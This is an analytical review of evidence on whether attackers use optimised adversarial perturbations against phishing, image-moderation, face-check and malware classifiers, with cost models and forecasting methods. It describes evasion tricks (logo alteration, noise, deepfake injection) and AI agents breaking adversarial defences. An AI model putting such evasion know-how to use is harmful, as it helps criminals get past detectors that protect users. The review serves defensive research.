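In *Attacking logo-based phishing website detectors with adversarial perturbations*, Lee, Xin and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network, the generator, to make such alterations. The generator takes a logo and produces a faint pattern to add to it. A logo recogniser then gives each brand a probability, and the training program adjusts the generator to try to bring every probability down to 0.5 or less. The patterns also worked against recognisers that were not used in the training.

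The researchers collected 28,263 logo images from 181 brands, which, according to earlier research, are the targets of 99% of phishing pages. They tested three types of recogniser, and the attack evaded them up to 95% of the time. In user studies with about 250 people, participants noticed no significant differences between the altered logos and the originals.

An optimised attack should suit phishers well. They control every pixel of the page, and they need a logo that looks right to the victim. As Lee and colleagues point out, they can also learn whether a detector has blocked the page by watching how many visitors arrive.

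Cruder changes can still work better. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024) altered the logos of 110 brands, put them back into screenshots of the real sites, and paired the screenshots with misspelled addresses such as "faceb00k". The table shows the share of the resulting pages that two logo-based detectors flagged as phishing.

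| Logo on the page | Flagged by Phishpedia | Flagged by PhishIntention |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 68% | 24% |
| Optimised patterns (five methods) | 53–62% | 20–22% |
| Rotated | 66% | 23% |
| Different font | 35% | 13% |
| Blurred | 32% | 9% |
| Different colours | 18% | 12% |
| Removed | 11% | 1% |

The best optimised pattern lowered Phishpedia's detection rate by 15 percentage points, while removing the logo lowered it by 56. PhishIntention missed most pages even when the logos were unaltered, probably because it also looks for a login form and some screenshots showed a site's main page.

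The comparison is somewhat unfair to the optimised patterns. Two of the five methods used Lee and colleagues' generator approach, trained on different types of recogniser from the one in Phishpedia, so a phisher who tuned a pattern to Phishpedia itself might do better. The figures also cover only detection, and a page without a logo may fool fewer people. A phisher would have to weigh that loss against the better chance of evading the detectors.

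### What phishers do to logos

Ji and colleagues also collected real phishing pages from an industry feed of reported addresses between July 2021 and July 2023. After removing error pages and limiting duplicates, they had 451,514 pages. They ran six detectors on these pages and reviewed 6,000 misses by hand, 1,000 for each detector.

Of the 1,000 pages that Phishpedia missed, 736 had visible differences that could explain the failure. The logo was out of date on 194 of them, had a different background on 157, was missing from 88 and had different colours on 58. Apruzzese and colleagues found the same kinds of simple trick on pages that confused a commercial detector.

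Many of these differences may not have been attempts at evasion, since an outdated logo may only mean that the phisher copied an old page. The six detectors were research models that the team had retrained, and phishers had no particular reason to target them.

The other missed pages had logos that looked right. The researchers examined 206 of the ones Phishpedia missed more closely, and 190 had similarity scores between 0.6 and the threshold of 0.83. They suggest that such near misses could indicate adversarial manipulation. This is weak evidence, because they had selected pages that the detector missed, so every score had to be below 0.83, and a logo that looks right would naturally score only slightly below that.

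They could have determined whether a logo had been optimised by subtracting the genuine logo file from the phisher's version, since an optimised attack would leave a faint pattern. But they did not know which file each phisher had started from, so optimised logos belong under "unknown" rather than stage 4.

### Altered images on social media

The best evidence about attackers' use of altered images comes from pornographic advertising in China, where social media sites remove explicit pictures. For *Stealthy Porn* (2019), Yuan, Tang and colleagues collected 4,042,698 images from two platforms, Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo, between March and August 2018. They were looking for explicit advertisements altered to get past automatic filters.

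Their search tool relied on two things that the advertisers couldn't hide. An advertisement needs contact details, so the tool kept only pictures with text or a QR code. The advertisement also has to remain appealing, so some part of the body must stay fairly clear. The tool therefore found each person in the picture and checked that region separately for explicit content. It then ran the whole picture through four publicly available detectors, including Google's and Baidu's, and reported the picture only if at least one of them had missed it.

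It found 4,353 altered advertisements, or about one image in 930. In a test on 500 labelled images, 91% of the images it flagged were in fact altered. That figure doesn't apply to the full collection, because half of the test images were altered advertisements. Yuan and colleagues describe more than 4,000 of their finds as confirmed, but don't explain how they confirmed them.

Of the pictures, 48.9% had added noise, 34.8% had something covering a sensitive area, 24.9% were at an angle and 19.0% were blurred. Colour changes, added textures and transparency each appeared in less than 4%. Many pictures combined several of these.

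Of the pictures in the collection, 35.6% got past all four detectors, and each detector missed at least 60%. These rates apply only to this collection, because the tool had already discarded every picture that all four caught. But Yuan and colleagues also altered 250 ordinary explicit pictures and confirmed that the tricks reduced the scores from Google's and Yahoo's detectors. Turning a picture by 45 degrees worked well, whereas turning it by 90 or 180 degrees made little difference, perhaps because the training data included pictures turned by those angles.

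The alterations were clearly meant to evade moderation. In one campaign, 1,238 of the 1,325 pictures were versions of the same image with different combinations of noise, blur, covering and colour. Advertisers also disguised their QR codes. A common open-source scanner could not read 595 of the 1,430 codes, but WeChat, the app their customers used, still could. This is strong evidence that simple alterations have reached stage 4 against image moderation.

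To see whether any of the advertisers used optimised attacks, the researchers searched their finds for pictures with almost invisible changes that fooled all four detectors. They found none. To test the search tool, they made 200 such pictures with a well-known gradient method aimed at Yahoo's detector. Yahoo's detector missed all 200, and the search tool caught 196.

This control test makes the negative result much stronger evidence than a search of an incident database would be. If one in a thousand pictures were of this kind, the chance of finding none among 4,353 would be about 1%. That calculation treats the pictures as independent, though, and 2,458 of them came from the three largest campaigns. The sample is therefore better evidence about the habits of a few busy groups than about thousands of separate attackers.

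The search was also narrow. An advertiser who wanted to beat only Baidu's filter didn't need to fool the other three detectors or keep the changes invisible. If someone had used a gradient to choose strong, visible noise, the researchers would have counted the picture under "noise" with the others. They reasonably concluded that the advertisers "likely" relied on a fixed set of tricks and not on gradient descent.

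Optimised attacks were feasible for this purpose. Debenedetti and colleagues later used one to get past a commercial detector of pornographic images, which puts the technique at stage 3 against image moderation. However, the Chinese data is from 2018, and such attacks have become easier to run since then.

### False video in face checks

Criminals have attacked face checks by other means. In a presentation attack, someone holds a photograph, a mask or a screen in front of the camera. Many systems counter this with a liveness test, which looks for signs of a living person, such as blinking. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds a prepared video to the software.

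The best-known injection case began in China in 2018. According to prosecutors in Shanghai, whose account became public in 2021, two people defeated the face check of a government tax system and issued false invoices worth about 500 million yuan ($76 million). MITRE's ATLAS catalogue lists the case as an incident and describes the method. The fraudsters bought personal details and high-quality photographs of other people's faces, then used software to turn the photographs into videos with movements such as blinking. They played the videos through modified phones, which sent them to the tax system in place of the camera picture.

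This is stage 4 for injected video against face checks, and the attack succeeded. The face recogniser matched a picture of the victim's face to the victim, so it did not make the kind of mistake that Sharif and colleagues exploited. The system failed because it treated the picture as live camera footage.

Deepfakes, which are synthetic pictures or videos of real people, usually work in the same way. Developers use gradients to train the software that makes them, but they train it to produce a convincing face, not to exploit a weakness in one bank's classifier. A deepfake that makes a face check accept an impostor can count as evasion, but it is an optimised perturbation only if someone has also adjusted its pixels against a model.

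Hong Kong's police described one such case, in which fraudsters used eight stolen identity cards for 90 loan applications and 54 bank account registrations between July and September 2023, and used deepfakes to trick face recognition at least 20 times. In November 2024 FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, said that banks had been reporting suspected deepfakes to it more often since 2023, particularly in forged identity documents. The banks' reports record suspicions, so they are better evidence of a trend than of any particular attack.

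The standards agency NIST revised its *Digital Identity Guidelines* in 2025 and now requires services that verify identity remotely to guard against injected video and forged media. The requirement shows that the agency takes these attacks seriously, but it isn't evidence of how often they succeed. None of this official material describes a criminal who used printed frames or an optimised pattern.

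### Why these cases don't settle the question

Face checks are a poor test of whether translation explains the lag. Translation is a problem for attackers who can't change the pixels directly, because the pattern has to survive printing, lighting and movement. But attackers who can feed images into the system can use the victim's own face instead of a pattern.

Logos and banned pictures are a fairer test. The attacker controls every pixel but still has to preserve the content, and an optimised pattern can make the picture look normal to people and harmless to the classifier. Yet the advertisers of 2018 used noise that anyone could see, and the phishing pages show only weak signs of anything more advanced. The difficulty of translation therefore can't be the only thing stopping attackers from using optimised attacks.

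The difficulty of building an altered file may still be enough to stop gradient attacks on malware detectors. An attacker needs both a way to build the file and a reason to prefer gradients to simpler tricks. Attackers who target image classifiers can already build altered images, but they still seem to have no reason to prefer gradients. If malware authors also lack a reason, better tools for building evasive files would not be enough for them to start using gradient attacks. But the image cases can't show whether the difficulty of building the file would stop a malware author who had a good reason.

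Malware authors might accept an evasion method that advertisers would consider a waste of effort, because they have much more to lose from a flagged file. An advertiser can post the same picture thousands of times and lose little when a filter catches some copies.

Human review also makes optimised attacks less valuable for images. A faint pattern can hide an explicit picture from a classifier, but any user or moderator who sees the picture will recognise it at once. By the end of August 2018, 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts that had posted the advertisements were gone, so even a picture that fooled the filter might not have lasted long. It is harder for people to see what a program does, so a malware author who fools the scanner may stay hidden for months.

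Reporting is also uneven. Yuan and colleagues could study the advertisements because they were public. Outsiders have no comparable collection of the videos that banks' face checks accept, so the public record depends on frauds that someone noticed and the police explained. A bank that finds an injected video may also assume that the injection explains the fraud and never check the pixels for an adversarial pattern.

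Such a pattern could now help a fraudster, because some identity services use classifiers to detect deepfakes. A fraudster with a synthetic video controls every pixel, but must fool the detector while keeping the face recognisable as the victim's. Ji and colleagues recommend rescaling pictures and removing noise to weaken optimised patterns in logos, and an investigator could try the same on accepted videos. If light cleaning sharply raised a video's deepfake score, but adding and then removing the same amount of random noise didn't do this to similar videos, someone had probably adjusted the pixels to fool the detector.

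## Why attackers choose cheaper methods

Phishers and spammers could optimise the images they publish, but they mostly seem to rely on crude changes such as blur and noise, possibly because these cost less and work often enough. If so, to predict whether criminals will adopt an attack, a forecaster has to consider not just whether it is possible but how it compares with their other ways of reaching the same goal.

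### The attacker's other options

Every study of adversarial examples sets rules for the attacker, such as how much of a picture they may change. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argues that researchers who study a set of rules for security reasons must give at least one convincing example of a situation where those rules apply. Even a rough outline of such a situation would be enough, and the paper calls this the "bare minimum". It accepts that research should also consider hypothetical threats, but favours situations drawn from the real world.

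Suppose a paper limits an attacker to slight changes to each pixel of a stop sign. Someone who wants cars to miss the sign could put a bag over it or take it down. The limit makes sense only if the attacker cares whether the sign looks normal to people passing by.

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that any attack will succeed with enough resources, so a defence works by making attacks require more resources or carry more risk. For example, it can make an attack take longer or make the attacker more likely to get caught. Attackers try to evade a detector only if they expect the gain to outweigh the resources and risk, and they prefer the strategy that achieves their aim with the least of both.

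Researchers have given these costs little attention. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 on attacks against machine learning or defences against them. Of the 88, 27% did not mention cost. According to their presentation, only three gave a figure in dollars, and none counted the attacker's working time.

Working time may be an attacker's largest expense. In 2022 Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, wrote that the expensive part for a criminal is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious mark in common, not optimising an adversarial example. He also asked why a vendor should give priority to adversarial examples when many more common attacks already get past detectors. This is one practitioner's opinion, but it fits the laboratory evidence. Pierazzi and colleagues'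 software altered most Android apps within minutes, but they first had to write it and collect the harmless code.

Intruders who are already inside a network may not need to fool the classifier. With an administrator's password, they can switch off the security software. Some ransomware groups install a legitimate driver with a known flaw and exploit the flaw to shut the software down. Drivers run with very high privileges, so this can work however accurate the classifier is. But the intruder has to get onto the computer first, and the program that disables the security software may itself have to evade it. Defenders may also notice that a computer has stopped reporting. This method therefore replaces evasion mainly in the later steps of an intrusion.

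The claim that attackers choose the cheapest method becomes circular if "cheapest" just means whatever attackers are doing, because no observation could then count against it. To test the claim, someone has to estimate the costs of several methods first and then check which ones attackers use.

### Facebook's four layers

A classifier is usually only one of the obstacles between an attacker and their goal. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Meta, describe how Facebook stops spam. In their example, someone who wants to post a pornographic picture with a link has to get the post through four layers of defence.

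1. The automation layer looks for scripts and bots. It blocks attackers who send many queries in a short time, as most black-box attacks do.
2. The access layer checks whether the account or access token is legitimate. Most malicious activity comes from fake or stolen accounts.
3. The activity layer looks at behaviour, such as how fast an account acts and how it interacts with other users.
4. The application layer examines the content itself, for example with a deep network that detects nudity.

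Researchers usually attack a model like the one in the last layer. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, most violations that reach this layer are small in scale and come from real users, because the earlier layers have stopped most organised abuse.

A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible. The layers share information, so an account that the second layer flags as slightly suspicious may face a stricter activity limit in the third. A separate component then selects the response, which may be to ban the user, remove the post, show a test for bots or wait. Two identical posts may get different responses, which makes it hard for the spammer to learn from the results.

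Some invented figures show how the layers affect the value of an adversarial image. Suppose 40% of a spammer's posts pass the first layer, and each of the other three layers lets through half of the posts that reach it. Then 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5% of the posts get through. An image that always fools the last layer doubles this to 10%. If the spammer instead buys stolen accounts that pass the second and third layers 90% of the time, the share rises to 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 16%.

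The comparison changes if the last layer is stricter. If it lets through only 20% of the posts that reach it, 2% of the spam gets past all the layers at the start. The perfect image raises this to 10%, and the stolen accounts raise it to about 6.5%. An optimised attack is therefore most useful where the model stops many posts that the other layers would let through. Apruzzese and colleagues don't report how much spam each of Facebook's layers stops, so outsiders can't make this calculation for the real system.

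In Facebook's *spam fighting scale recap* (2015), engineering manager Jonathan Gross explains that attackers abandon campaigns that don't make money. Facebook raised the cost of spamming by making developer accounts scarcer and requiring more verification, and it reduced the income from each campaign by working to detect spam sooner. Gross also advises that changing the product is often better than building a spam classifier.

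### The 2021 phishing-evasion contest

CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021) describes a public contest that allows a rare comparison of several methods against the same target. Contestants received ten phishing pages and had to change each page's code so that seven detectors classified it as legitimate, while it still looked exactly the same in a browser. Each detector returned a phishing probability, and contestants scored a point each time they got it below 0.1, for a maximum of 70. Ties went to the team with fewer queries.

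Each detector was harder to fool than the one before. The first accepted every feature value as it was. Each later detector limited more features to a set range than the last, so that contestants couldn't win by adding a huge number of some harmless element to a page.

| Place | Points | Queries | What is known about the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 70 | 320 | Two people, last submission on day 42 |
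| 2nd | 70 | 343 | No published account |
| 3rd | 70 | 608 | One person, finished on day 12 |
| 4th | 70 | 9,982 | Probably automated |
| 9th | 3 | 110,222 | No published account |

According to Apruzzese and colleagues, the first- and third-placed teams relied only on their expertise. The third-placed contestant, Ryan Reeves, looked through popular websites until he found a harmless page that all seven detectors accepted, then combined it with the phishing pages. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, disguised the original code and added text from the Bible to make the mix of characters look more natural. Neither method needed a gradient or a substitute model.

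Reeves sent nearly twice as many queries as the winners but may have spent less time on the contest. Reeves spent at most 12 person-days, while the two winners, who submitted their last entry on day 42, may have spent up to 84. This overstates the difference, because the winners waited to see how others did and probably didn't work on the problem every day. The fourth-placed team sent 31 times as many queries as the winners but may have done the least work, since a program could send them. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that query counts can be a misleading measure of effort.

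The contest is weaker evidence that optimised attacks take more effort, because its rules discouraged them. Kaspersky's team writes on Securelist, its research site, that it considered training copies of the detectors but dropped the idea after seeing that the leader had a perfect score with only 343 queries. Training copies would have taken far too many. A criminal with a stolen credit card and a hundred accounts might not mind sending 10,000. But the detectors returned exact probabilities and never banned anyone, so the contestants had more help than most phishers would get.

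The contest does show that people who knew web pages well could beat these detectors without any adversarial machine learning. CUJO AI had tried the task itself and needed about 5,000 queries and a few days of intense effort, even though its testers knew something about how the detectors worked.

### When an expensive attack pays for itself

An attack that costs more to develop can be cheaper in the long run. Suppose a phisher can alter logos by hand for $10 a page, and one page in 20 gets past the detector. Each success costs $200. An optimised attack costs $5,000 to build, but after that each page costs $1 and nine in ten get through, so each success costs about $1.11.

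If F is the cost of building the optimised attack, s the cost per success of the simple trick and o the running cost per success of the optimised one, the optimised attack is cheaper overall once the number of successes n satisfies

n > F / (s − o) = 5,000 / (200 − 1.11) ≈ 25.1.

It therefore breaks even at the 26th success. The table also includes a case in which the defender retrains the detector after every ten successes, so the phisher has to rebuild the attack from the beginning each time.

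| Successes | Simple trick | Optimised, no retraining | Optimised, rebuilt after every 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $2,000 | $5,011 | $5,011 |
| 25 | $5,000 | $5,028 | $15,028 |
| 26 | $5,200 | $5,029 | $15,029 |
| 100 | $20,000 | $5,111 | $50,111 |

With retraining, the optimised attack costs about $501 per success and never catches up. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) recommend changing the model regularly because every attack takes time to prepare and loses its value when the model changes. They consider retraining every three months slow.

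The result depends on assuming that retraining stops the old attack completely, but in the Gmail study, changes prepared on several models at once often fooled a new one. It also depends on assuming that rebuilding the attack costs as much as building it the first time, but a phisher who already has the software may only need to run it again. In this example, the optimised attack is still the better choice despite the retraining if each rebuild costs less than about $1,990.

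Better defences against simple tricks can also make the optimised attack worthwhile. If the vendor trains its detector to recognise altered logos, and this raises the cost of the simple trick to $1,000 per success, the optimised attack pays for itself with the sixth success, soon enough to make a profit before the detector changes. A criminal who sells the tool can also spread the $5,000 across many customers, although the vendor would then see more examples and might retrain sooner.

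Allodi, Massacci and Williams found a similar pattern in attacks on ordinary software. *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (2022) shows mathematically that the large initial cost of developing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, gives attackers a reason to delay developing new ones. The model predicts that attackers who target many computers will mostly use one flaw per software version, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and be slow to adopt new ones. Data on many real attacks supported these predictions.

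The quick attacks on LiteLLM don't contradict this, because they used a familiar technique that took few resources to develop. The theory is about mass attackers, and a spy who needs to get into one ministry has fewer old exploits to choose from.

Cost per success also leaves out how much each success is worth. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data Through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev et al., 2023), which studies models that work on rows of a table, argues that cost can matter more to an attacker than keeping the change hard to notice, and that some adversarial examples are worth more than others. An attack that costs $501 per success would lose money on a theft of $300 but make a large profit on one of $50,000. Attackers with valuable targets may therefore adopt optimised methods long before ordinary phishers do, particularly if the simple trick doesn't work on those targets.

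### When the optimised attack is cheap

Some optimised attacks take less work to build than others. The Gmail researchers who attacked Magika, the file-type detector, could download its parameters, so they didn't need to train a substitute model or send thousands of queries to a product that might report them.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* responds to the claim that real attackers don't compute gradients. It accepts that an attacker might try random changes instead, but notes that the gradient is good at identifying the bytes that matter. Testing more candidate changes at each step improved the paper's attack only up to a point.

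This is a good reason to use a gradient if one is available, but it doesn't show that criminals will. An attacker with a copy of the model can test random changes on their own computer at almost no cost. The published parameters would help with either method, and the gradient mainly saves computing time. If computing time is cheap and programmers are expensive, attackers may still prefer random search because it is easier to write.

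Intrusion detectors are at the other extreme. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* reports the view that the most practical attacks on them are simple blind changes, such as random padding. An outsider who can't see the detector's answers would need a lot of resources to find out whether an optimised attack was working.

### AI and the price of skill

If optimised attacks are expensive mainly because they take an expert's time, AI systems that can do the expert's work could change which methods attackers choose. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents, which are language models that can run programs and revise their own work, could do part of it. Each agent received a description of a defence against adversarial examples, along with the code that implemented it, and had to produce images that defeated the defence.

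The researchers started with more than 600,000 research papers and narrowed them down to 211 on suitable defences with public code. Most of that code would not run even after a few hours of effort. They kept 51 working implementations from 46 papers and added 24 simplified ones from a course on evaluating such defences. One agent, using the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, succeeded on 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the implementations from the papers. Another agent succeeded on 54% and 21% respectively.

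Both agents did much worse on the original code, which was messier and less well documented. Giving an agent the published paper that explained how to break a defence didn't significantly help. This suggests that the hard part was applying the method to unfamiliar code, which is similar to the engineering work that Berlin described as expensive.

These results are from March 2025 and shouldn't be used to estimate what current systems can do, because AI models have improved greatly since then. The test was easier than a real attack in one respect, as the agents could read the defence's code. All the defences were for images, so the agents never had to keep a malicious program working. Success on this benchmark would show that AI had made some expert work cheaper, but an attacker would still have to get information about the target and build a working file.

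AI can also make the attacker's other options easier. Carlini and colleagues note that there are probably thousands of online tutorials on exploiting memory errors and far less material on adversarial examples, so models may be much better at conventional attacks. In *Failure got cheap*, a post on a personal blog, lucavauda writes that the AI model Mythos produces working exploits 72.4% of the time. A year earlier, according to the post, a leading model had only come close to finding an already known flaw.

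The same post reports that the exploit buyer Crowdfense still offers up to $7 million for a complete attack on an iPhone and up to $5 million for one on an Android phone. Those offers suggest that the most valuable exploits remain scarce, but they are maximum prices and don't show what an exploit costs to develop. The post is also a second-hand source for the 72.4% figure, so both the offers and that figure are weak evidence.

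In the phishing example, suppose AI reduces the cost of building the optimised attack from $5,000 to $500 and changes nothing else. The attack then pays for itself with the third success, well before the detector changes. But if AI also cuts the cost of the simple trick tenfold, to $20 per success, the threshold is 500 / (20 − 1.11), or about 26.5. The attacker now needs 27 successes, one more than before AI lowered either cost. Anyone who forecasts that optimised attacks will spread because AI makes them easier therefore needs a reason to expect the cost of those attacks to fall faster than the cost of simpler ones.

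AI may help less with simple tricks, which already require little skill, than with optimised attacks, which need skills that few criminals have. But simple tricks also take labour, such as building and testing pages, and AI can do that too. To find out which effect is larger, researchers could give the same agent both kinds of task against the same detector and compare the cost per success.

### Managing the risk without robust models

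If attackers usually have cheaper options, defenders may not need a robust model, one that an attacker can't easily fool. Raff and colleagues argue that most companies don't need one yet. Robust models are usually less accurate on ordinary inputs, and training one can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing.

They compare the errors that each kind of model would make. A is the accuracy of the normal model, p is the share of inputs that are adversarial attacks, and z is the accuracy lost by making the model robust. They assume that every attack fools the normal model. In their equation, the robust model makes errors on attacks at the same rate as on ordinary inputs. If all errors cost the same, the two models break even when

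z = A × p.

If the normal model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, z is 0.95 percentage points. Out of 10,000 inputs, the normal model gets 495 of the 9,900 ordinary ones wrong and misses all 100 attacks, which makes 595 errors. A robust model with an accuracy of 94.05% also makes 595 errors. If the robust model is any less accurate than that, the company is better off with the normal model.

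The calculation so far ignores the extra cost of training. If this comes to D per prediction, the robust model is worthwhile only if the cost of an error, c, is greater than

D / (A × p − z).

If the robust model loses 0.5 percentage points of accuracy and costs an extra $90,000, spread over a million predictions, then D is $0.09 and c must be more than 0.09 / 0.0045 = $20. If z is larger than A × p, the robust model makes more errors overall and is not worthwhile whatever the training budget. In the Gmail study, training against 15-byte changes reduced accuracy from 99% to below 90%, so by this measure more than 9% of all files would have to be adversarial to justify the loss.

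Raff and colleagues recommend cheaper ways to reduce the risk. A company can require a credit card or a security key before anyone can query the model, or add rules written by people. It can also digitally sign each training example and its label, so that any later tampering is visible. Signatures wouldn't stop the clean-label attack by Severi and colleagues, because the files are already poisoned when the vendor receives them.

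To help estimate p, the company should also have people carefully check a random sample of predictions. If attacks made up 1% of inputs, a random sample of 300 would contain none only about 5% of the time. Finding none is therefore good evidence that p is below 1%, provided the reviewers can recognise an attack, but it can't rule out an attacker who sends one file in a million.

An attacker can often reach the same goal without fooling a model. Raff and colleagues note that someone who could secretly alter a medical scan to change a diagnosis could more easily alter the patient's written record. Malware authors can use ready-made tools for packing, which compresses or disguises a program's contents until it runs. Raff and colleagues say packing is an easier way to evade all modern antivirus systems than adversarial machine learning. This probably doesn't hold for every product, since some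 vendors treat packing itself as suspicious.

Their case is weakest for some of the companies that build security classifiers. They reviewed eight published attacks and concluded that robust models seem most useful after a data breach has exposed a model, or when customers receive a copy that attackers can take apart, as is often the case with antivirus software. They call robust machine learning one of the only viable solutions to the Cylance bypass. They also consider poisoning unrealistic for the average company, but spammers repeatedly tried it on Gmail's filter.

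The assumption that all errors cost the same also matters. Suppose a malware detector with 95% accuracy scans a million files, 100 of which are adversarial, and making it robust would lower its accuracy by one percentage point. The robust version makes about 10,000 more ordinary errors and stops 94 of the 100 attacks. Leaving aside the cost of training, robustness is worthwhile only if a successful attack costs more than about 106 times as much as an ordinary error. A ransomware infection can easily cost a company more than 106 false alarms. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that unequal costs can make robustness worthwhile, as with a fraudster who moves a loan to a country that won't help recover it.

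A more serious objection is that p depends on what the defender does. Attackers avoid optimised methods while simpler ones are cheaper, so a company's audits may find no adversarial attacks for years. If the company then blocks the simple methods, attackers have a reason to switch. In the phishing example, the optimised attack lost money when the simple trick cost $200 per success and the detector changed after ten successes, but made money once the simple trick cost $1,000. The company could not have predicted this change from its past estimates of p.

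Raff and colleagues concede much of this. They expect that if a company improves only its standard security and its ordinary models, adversarial attacks will "eventually become the lowest-effort attack vector". They therefore want companies to include robustness in their long-term plans, and advise governments, banks and suppliers of widely used models to assess the risk now. The remaining disagreement is about when to start. A company that waits for an audit to find an attack may have to keep using a vulnerable model while it develops a robust one. Its own testers could give an earlier warning by measuring, every few months, how much time and money they need to get past the detector with simple tricks and with optimised ones.

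## Methods for forecasting which attack comes next

To prepare for attacks that its own audits have not yet found, a company needs a forecast. It can extrapolate from image research, score the risks to its own system, ask experts, or fit a statistical model to past attacks. Only statistical predictions have been routinely checked against what attackers later did, and they cover software flaws, not attacks on machine learning models.

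### Extrapolating from image research

Rosenberg and colleagues arrived at their 2021 predictions by sorting published attacks and looking for combinations that were missing. They describe each attack by seven properties:

- the attacker's goal, which may be to obtain information, cause wrong answers or make the system unavailable
- the attacker's knowledge of the model
- the attacker's access to the training data
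- whether the attack takes place during training or use
- its targeting, meaning whether it aims for any wrong label, one particular label, or an error only when a trigger is present
- the features it changes
- its output, which may be a working file or only altered feature values

They then picked out five gaps in security research and summarised progress on the same attacks elsewhere, mainly on images. The gaps were backdoors, slowdown attacks, model extraction, exploits of machine learning software, and end-to-end attacks on network and industrial detectors. Fewer than 10% of the published attacks on those detectors were end-to-end.

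Image researchers spent several years altering feature values before others fooled a model with physical road signs in 2018. In their argument about end-to-end attacks, Rosenberg and colleagues predicted that security research would develop in the same order. They expected attackers to add features to a file, change only the features that are safe to change, or transform the whole file at once, for example by packing it. This method produces a list of attacks to expect, without dates or probabilities.

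The prediction depends on the assumption that security research follows image research. For *FRAME*, a risk-scoring method, Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025) collected publications on attacks from leading conferences and journals, and found that 56% concerned computer vision and 21% cyber security. If every paper were equally likely to be the first to try an idea, an idea tried in both fields would appear first in image research 56 / (56 + 21) = 73% of the time, even if neither field copied the other. A forecaster can therefore learn little from such a lead about what security researchers will do next.

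Security has also led in some areas. Rosenberg and colleagues themselves cite a 2006 attack that tricked a defence system into blocking legitimate traffic. Their examples of end-to-end attacks include a 2014 attack on PDF detectors, four years before the one on road signs. In the collection by Shapira and colleagues, attacks on availability make up 14% of the records for networks and 7% for cyber security, compared with 4% overall. But images came first for backdoors and sponge examples, so the assumption that they lead has to be checked for each attack.

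The method also treats a missing combination as one that researchers or attackers haven't tried yet. Without counting the choice of features, the survey's categories allow 3 × 4 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 576 combinations. Many are impossible, such as adding training examples without access to the training data. Others differ only in ways that don't matter in security. For example, an image model may have a thousand labels, so forcing it to choose a particular wrong one is harder than causing any error, but a malware detector with two labels can be wrong about a given file in only one way. Most combinations will therefore stay empty, including perhaps some that are possible but wouldn't earn an attacker anything.

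Finally, published attacks help forecast crime only if publication predicts criminal use. Rosenberg and colleagues give each attack a plus or minus on five criteria: reasonable attacker knowledge, end-to-end output, a success rate above 90%, representative data and representative features. The printed eyeglass frames of 2016 get a plus on all five, but the documented frauds against face checks used injected video and deepfakes. The criteria measure whether an attack could work but not whether a criminal would prefer it. The 90% threshold could also mislead a forecaster, since a spammer may make money from an attack that works one time in 20.

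Extrapolation is useful for listing candidate attacks. It forecasts papers more reliably than crimes, because researchers are rewarded for filling a gap and criminals aren't.

### Scoring the risks to one system

FRAME starts with a particular system and attacker, such as a customer or an outsider. ChatGPT rewrites a questionnaire to suit the system, and someone who knows the system answers it. The questions cover how easily the attacker could alter the training data, what feedback the model gives, how often the owner retrains it, and how much damage different failures would cause. FRAME converts the answers about security and damage into numbers from 0 to 1.

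FRAME also has a table that links each attack to the conditions it requires, from a list of 18, and to the harm it does. It estimates success rates from figures that a language model extracted from published papers. When Shapira and colleagues checked 50 records by hand, the average accuracy score was 0.8. If no published attack matches the system exactly, FRAME averages results from less similar systems and gives closer matches more weight.

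To calculate a risk score, FRAME first multiplies the scores of the required conditions to get the feasibility F. It then puts F on a logarithmic scale where the least feasible attack on the list is 0 and the most feasible is 1. For an attack that can only be carried out digitally, and leaving out a tiny constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero, the rest is

N = (ln F − ln F_min) / (ln F_max − ln F_min)

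risk = 10 × N × success rate × impact.

Suppose evasion is the most feasible attack on a mail filter, with F = 0.5, and the least feasible attack has F = 0.01. Evasion then has N = 1. With a success rate of 0.7 and an impact of 0.9, its risk is 6.3. A backdoor needs six conditions, each scoring 0.5, so F is 0.5⁶, or about 0.016, and N is about 0.11. Even with a success rate of 0.9 and the same impact, its risk is only about 0.9.

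That result depends on how the questionnaire divides the conditions. If its designers had combined two of the six into one question, also scored at 0.5, the backdoor's risk would rise to about 2.4 even though the system hadn't changed. The scores are also relative, because adding a more feasible attack to the list lowers N for the others. A score of 6 therefore doesn't mean a 60% chance of an attack.

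The paper's formula for impact also appears to contain a mistake. Shapira and colleagues write that impact rises with the severity of the harm, but the printed formula, ∏(1 − severity), gives a lower impact as severity rises. They probably meant 1 − ∏(1 − severity).

Shapira and colleagues applied FRAME to six working systems. The table compares a filter for malicious email with software that directs traffic in a mobile phone network. The attacker targeting the filter is an outsider who can send messages and see whether they arrive, while the one targeting the network software controls a group of connected devices.

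| Rank | Email filter | Network traffic software |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evasion by testing variants (7.48) | Backdoor using correctly labelled data (7.0) |
| 2 | Evasion with a substitute trained on similar data (6.87) | Poisoning that makes the service worse for everyone (6.41) |
| 3 | Evasion with a substitute trained on the filter's own data (6.48) | Evasion by testing variants (5.54) |
| 4 | Reconstructing emails from the training data (6.22) | Evasion with a substitute (5.39) |
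| 5 | Finding out whether an email was in the training data (4.47) | Slowdown attack with a substitute (3.44) |

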